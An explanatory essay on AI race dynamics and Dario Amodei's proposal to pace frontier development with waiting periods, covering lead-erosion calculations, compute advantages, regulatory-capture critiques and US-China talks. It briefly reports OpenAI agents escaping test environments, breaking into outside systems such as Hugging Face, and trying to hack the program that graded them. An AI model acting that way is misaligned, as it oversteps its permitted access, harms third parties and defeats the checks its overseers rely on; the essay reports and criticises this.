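Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to take the gamble as long as losing is worth at least as much, so the most safety the leader can afford is

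*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, can afford only 30% safety, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise its safety to 60%.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2. The maximum of 2 is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. Enmity is 1 for bitter rivals and 0.5 for milder ones.

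| What each team knows | Risk with 2 bitter rivals | Risk with 5 bitter rivals | Risk with 2 milder rivals | Risk with 5 milder rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win the more teams there are.

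The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to respond. A team that doesn't know its position may already be well ahead, so it has less to gain by cutting safety. AI developers in 2026 are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, because they can tell roughly where their rivals stand from public tests, though they can't see unreleased models.

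The model assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, which is doubtful. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer of 2026, the company's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. If accidents like these cause longer delays than the missing precautions would have, a careful developer could finish first.

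### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

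Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on safety research. In the September essay, he asks companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to help companies agree on limits, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

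In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to enforce this. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its most specific proposal, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would also let official testers block a release or a training run.

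Amodei still opposes a complete pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. For the same reason, the September plan includes both talks with China and continued export controls.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment. Safety and security staff can use a new model during that time. The company has also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has not stopped all development, although some reports implied it had. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the decision as a pause on a release, though Anthropic delayed pretraining too.

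Anthropic CEO Amodei said that no safety incident caused the company to delay training its latest AI model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. More than 100 employees who build models are now moving to safety and security, joining dozens who had already moved.

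The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Slowing to half its present speed would therefore only return Anthropic to its pace of late 2025.

A waiting period can block the use of a new model or the training of the next one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers blocking use. If each new version triggered a pause in training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Methods would also improve during the pause, so the next training run may produce a bigger jump. Under annawang's proposal, the wait would start when the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so the developer couldn't falsely claim an earlier start date.

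### How quickly would waiting use up a lead?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial", ABC News reports, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Take a leader with a six-month lead, or 182 days, that waits 75 days with every generation, the middle of Amodei's range. If each wait delays the next generation by the full 75 days and the rival keeps its own pace, the lead lasts for

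182 / 75 ≈ 2.4 generations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 an average of 108 days apart. If each counts as a generation and every future one takes 75 days longer, the lead would be gone in about 15 months.

This calculation assumes that research stops during the wait, but researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays progress by only

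*W* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If a model would make research 1.5 times as fast, waiting 75 days to use it sets the leader back 25 days. If each generation brings the same delay, the lead lasts for about seven generations.

If the leader slows down, the rival may too, because some of its progress depends on copying the leader's methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Let *p* be the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the rival. If *p* is one half, a 75-day delay for the leader delays the rival by 37.5 days, so the lead shrinks by 37.5 days instead of 75.

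| Share of the delay passed on to the rival | Lead lasts, if research stops for 75 days | Lead lasts, if research continues and *k* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 generations | 7.3 generations |
| A quarter | 3.2 generations | 9.7 generations |
| Half | 4.9 generations | 14.6 generations |
| Three quarters | 9.7 generations | 29.1 generations |

However the leader divides up its waiting, the total delay it can afford before the rival draws level is its lead, *L*, divided by the share of the delay that the rival escapes:

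*L* / (1 − *p*)

A leader with a six-month lead can slow down for six months before the rival catches up if the rival copies nothing, a year if half the delay passes on to the rival, and two years if three quarters does. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wants, the leader would therefore need a longer lead, a rival that depends heavily on it, or a rival that agrees to wait. Nobody has measured *p*, the share of the delay that passes on, but Chinese developers spend so much compute on their own experiments that it would be risky to assume it is above one half.

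A leader can also lower *p* by mistake. If it sells a new model during the wait, its rivals can use that model for the research the leader has given up. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes it harder for rivals to do this.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the year or two Amodei wants.

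By those figures, a leader that starts six months ahead and waits 60 days per generation would still reach superintelligence 56 days before a rival that did not slow down. If the pattern holds, waiting 90 days per generation would delay the leader by about 184 days in total, which would use up the whole lead. The exact numbers depend on a forecast of unprecedented events, but Amodei's range seems close to the most that a six-month lead allows.

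Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14 days are absurdly few. Even if AI made no progress during the waits, they would gain only 84 days over six generations. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less absolute but considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

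Anthropic's closest competitors are American, which helps to explain the short wait. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, a 75-day delay would erase that lead, and a 14-day delay for each model generation would erase it in about four generations. The real lead may be smaller, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 in November. A law that made both companies wait would not change their positions relative to each other. The delay could then be drawn from the American lead over China, which is much longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

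### Is the real American advantage compute?

Parrack accepts the safety case for pacing and thinks the United States can slow down without weakening its competitive position too much, because its roughly ninefold advantage in compute matters more than its research lead of a few months. In Parrack's version of pacing, companies would run research below full speed, perhaps with a cap on the compute they use for it, while continuing to sell and use AI.

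Parrack puts the ratio of compute between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at 3.5 to 1. If the two divide their compute in the same way and have equally capable models, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research speed with 29% of its own research compute. With 57%, twice the Chinese amount, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the other 43% for safety and security while its lead continued to grow.

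The United States could also use much more AI than China. Suppose it has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for other work and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each used half a unit to do the same research separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

Pacing might even protect the lead if the leader uses the time to improve security, because a rival that steals a model's weights can eliminate a six-month lead overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND to argue that AI companies are not on track to keep out a determined state.

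Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute when American companies cannot.** Four equal Chinese laboratories working together would have more compute than one American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them. The American government could respond by helping its own companies to pool theirs, though it would have to notice the Chinese project in time.
- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** China's share of the world's compute would then grow while American research was running slowly. A government could reduce this risk by tying the research cap to the compute ratio and raising it if China gained chips faster than expected.
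- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It could misjudge how good China's unreleased models are, for example. Parrack's main argument offers some reassurance here, since the United States could still run about nine times as much AI if the two countries' models were equally good.

The argument is weakest if China pulls ahead, because running more copies of a weaker model doesn't always make up for lacking a better one. For example, running nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 would probably not have produced the most valuable exploits in the ExploitBench test, which K3 never managed. If AI progress were also accelerating, a small error in judging the lead could result in a large capability gap within months. The compute advantage is a good reason to think the United States could catch up, but falling behind would still be risky.

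### A gift to China, or protection for Anthropic?

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Rules requiring owners to be able to withdraw their models would stop American companies from competing, since nobody can withdraw published weights.

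The November proposal would probably spare today's American open-weight models, because it covers only companies at or near the frontier and even Amazon's Ergo is months behind. But it would hinder an American company that wanted to publish a frontier model. On superintelligence, Leavy has a good case against the United States alone slowing down for a year or more, because a rival six months behind would probably overtake it. The case against a 14-day wait is much weaker. Finishing first would also be of little value if the winner could not control what it had built.

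David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competition. Outside tests and resident evaluators do cost money, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a newcomer to the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the rules, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

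Some parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. A waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because it delays the use of its main advantage. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite. Still, if every company waits equally, the current leaders are likely to stay ahead, so an independent agency should set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

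The plan can easily look like containment to Beijing. Amodei supports the chip measures in the annual defence bill, which the Chinese government has already denounced. Under Amodei's terms, China would slow its own AI development while the United States kept its lead and restricted China's supply of chips.

This is a serious problem for the plan, because the compute gap that gives the United States room to pace its development also makes pacing unattractive to China. American negotiators could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits they can verify, but that would give up part of the advantage Parrack's argument depends on.

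### What would an agreement with China change?

If China also waited, the American lead would shrink only by the difference between the two countries' delays. With equal delays of 75 days per generation, a six-month lead would still be six months after ten generations. Both countries could then gain the extra year or two for safety research while keeping their relative positions. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, an agreement would let the teams choose more safety than competition normally allows, and greater trust would lower the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities makes the race safer in their model but can make trust harder to build.

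A waiting period would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to know which models a company had trained and what its researchers were using them for. They can count chips and data centres more easily, but the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Evaluators working inside the companies could see how the chips were being used. Amodei compares them to the officials that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the United States and China would each have to admit inspectors the other trusted to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI or Moonshot and Alibaba, and both governments would worry about spies.

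The leader can tolerate imperfect inspections better than the follower can. If China secretly skipped its waits and the United States found out after one generation, the United States would have lost at most 75 days of its 182-day lead and could abandon the agreement while still ahead. If it took three generations to find out, the lead could be gone. China starts out behind, and American cheating would widen the gap, so China would have good reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs.

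The two summits between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2026 produced nothing close to this. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could be valuable if an AI system attacked foreign computers without anyone's orders, because one government could tell the other that the attack was an accident.

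After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even if both countries kept to the agreement, they could still develop new models as fast as they liked.
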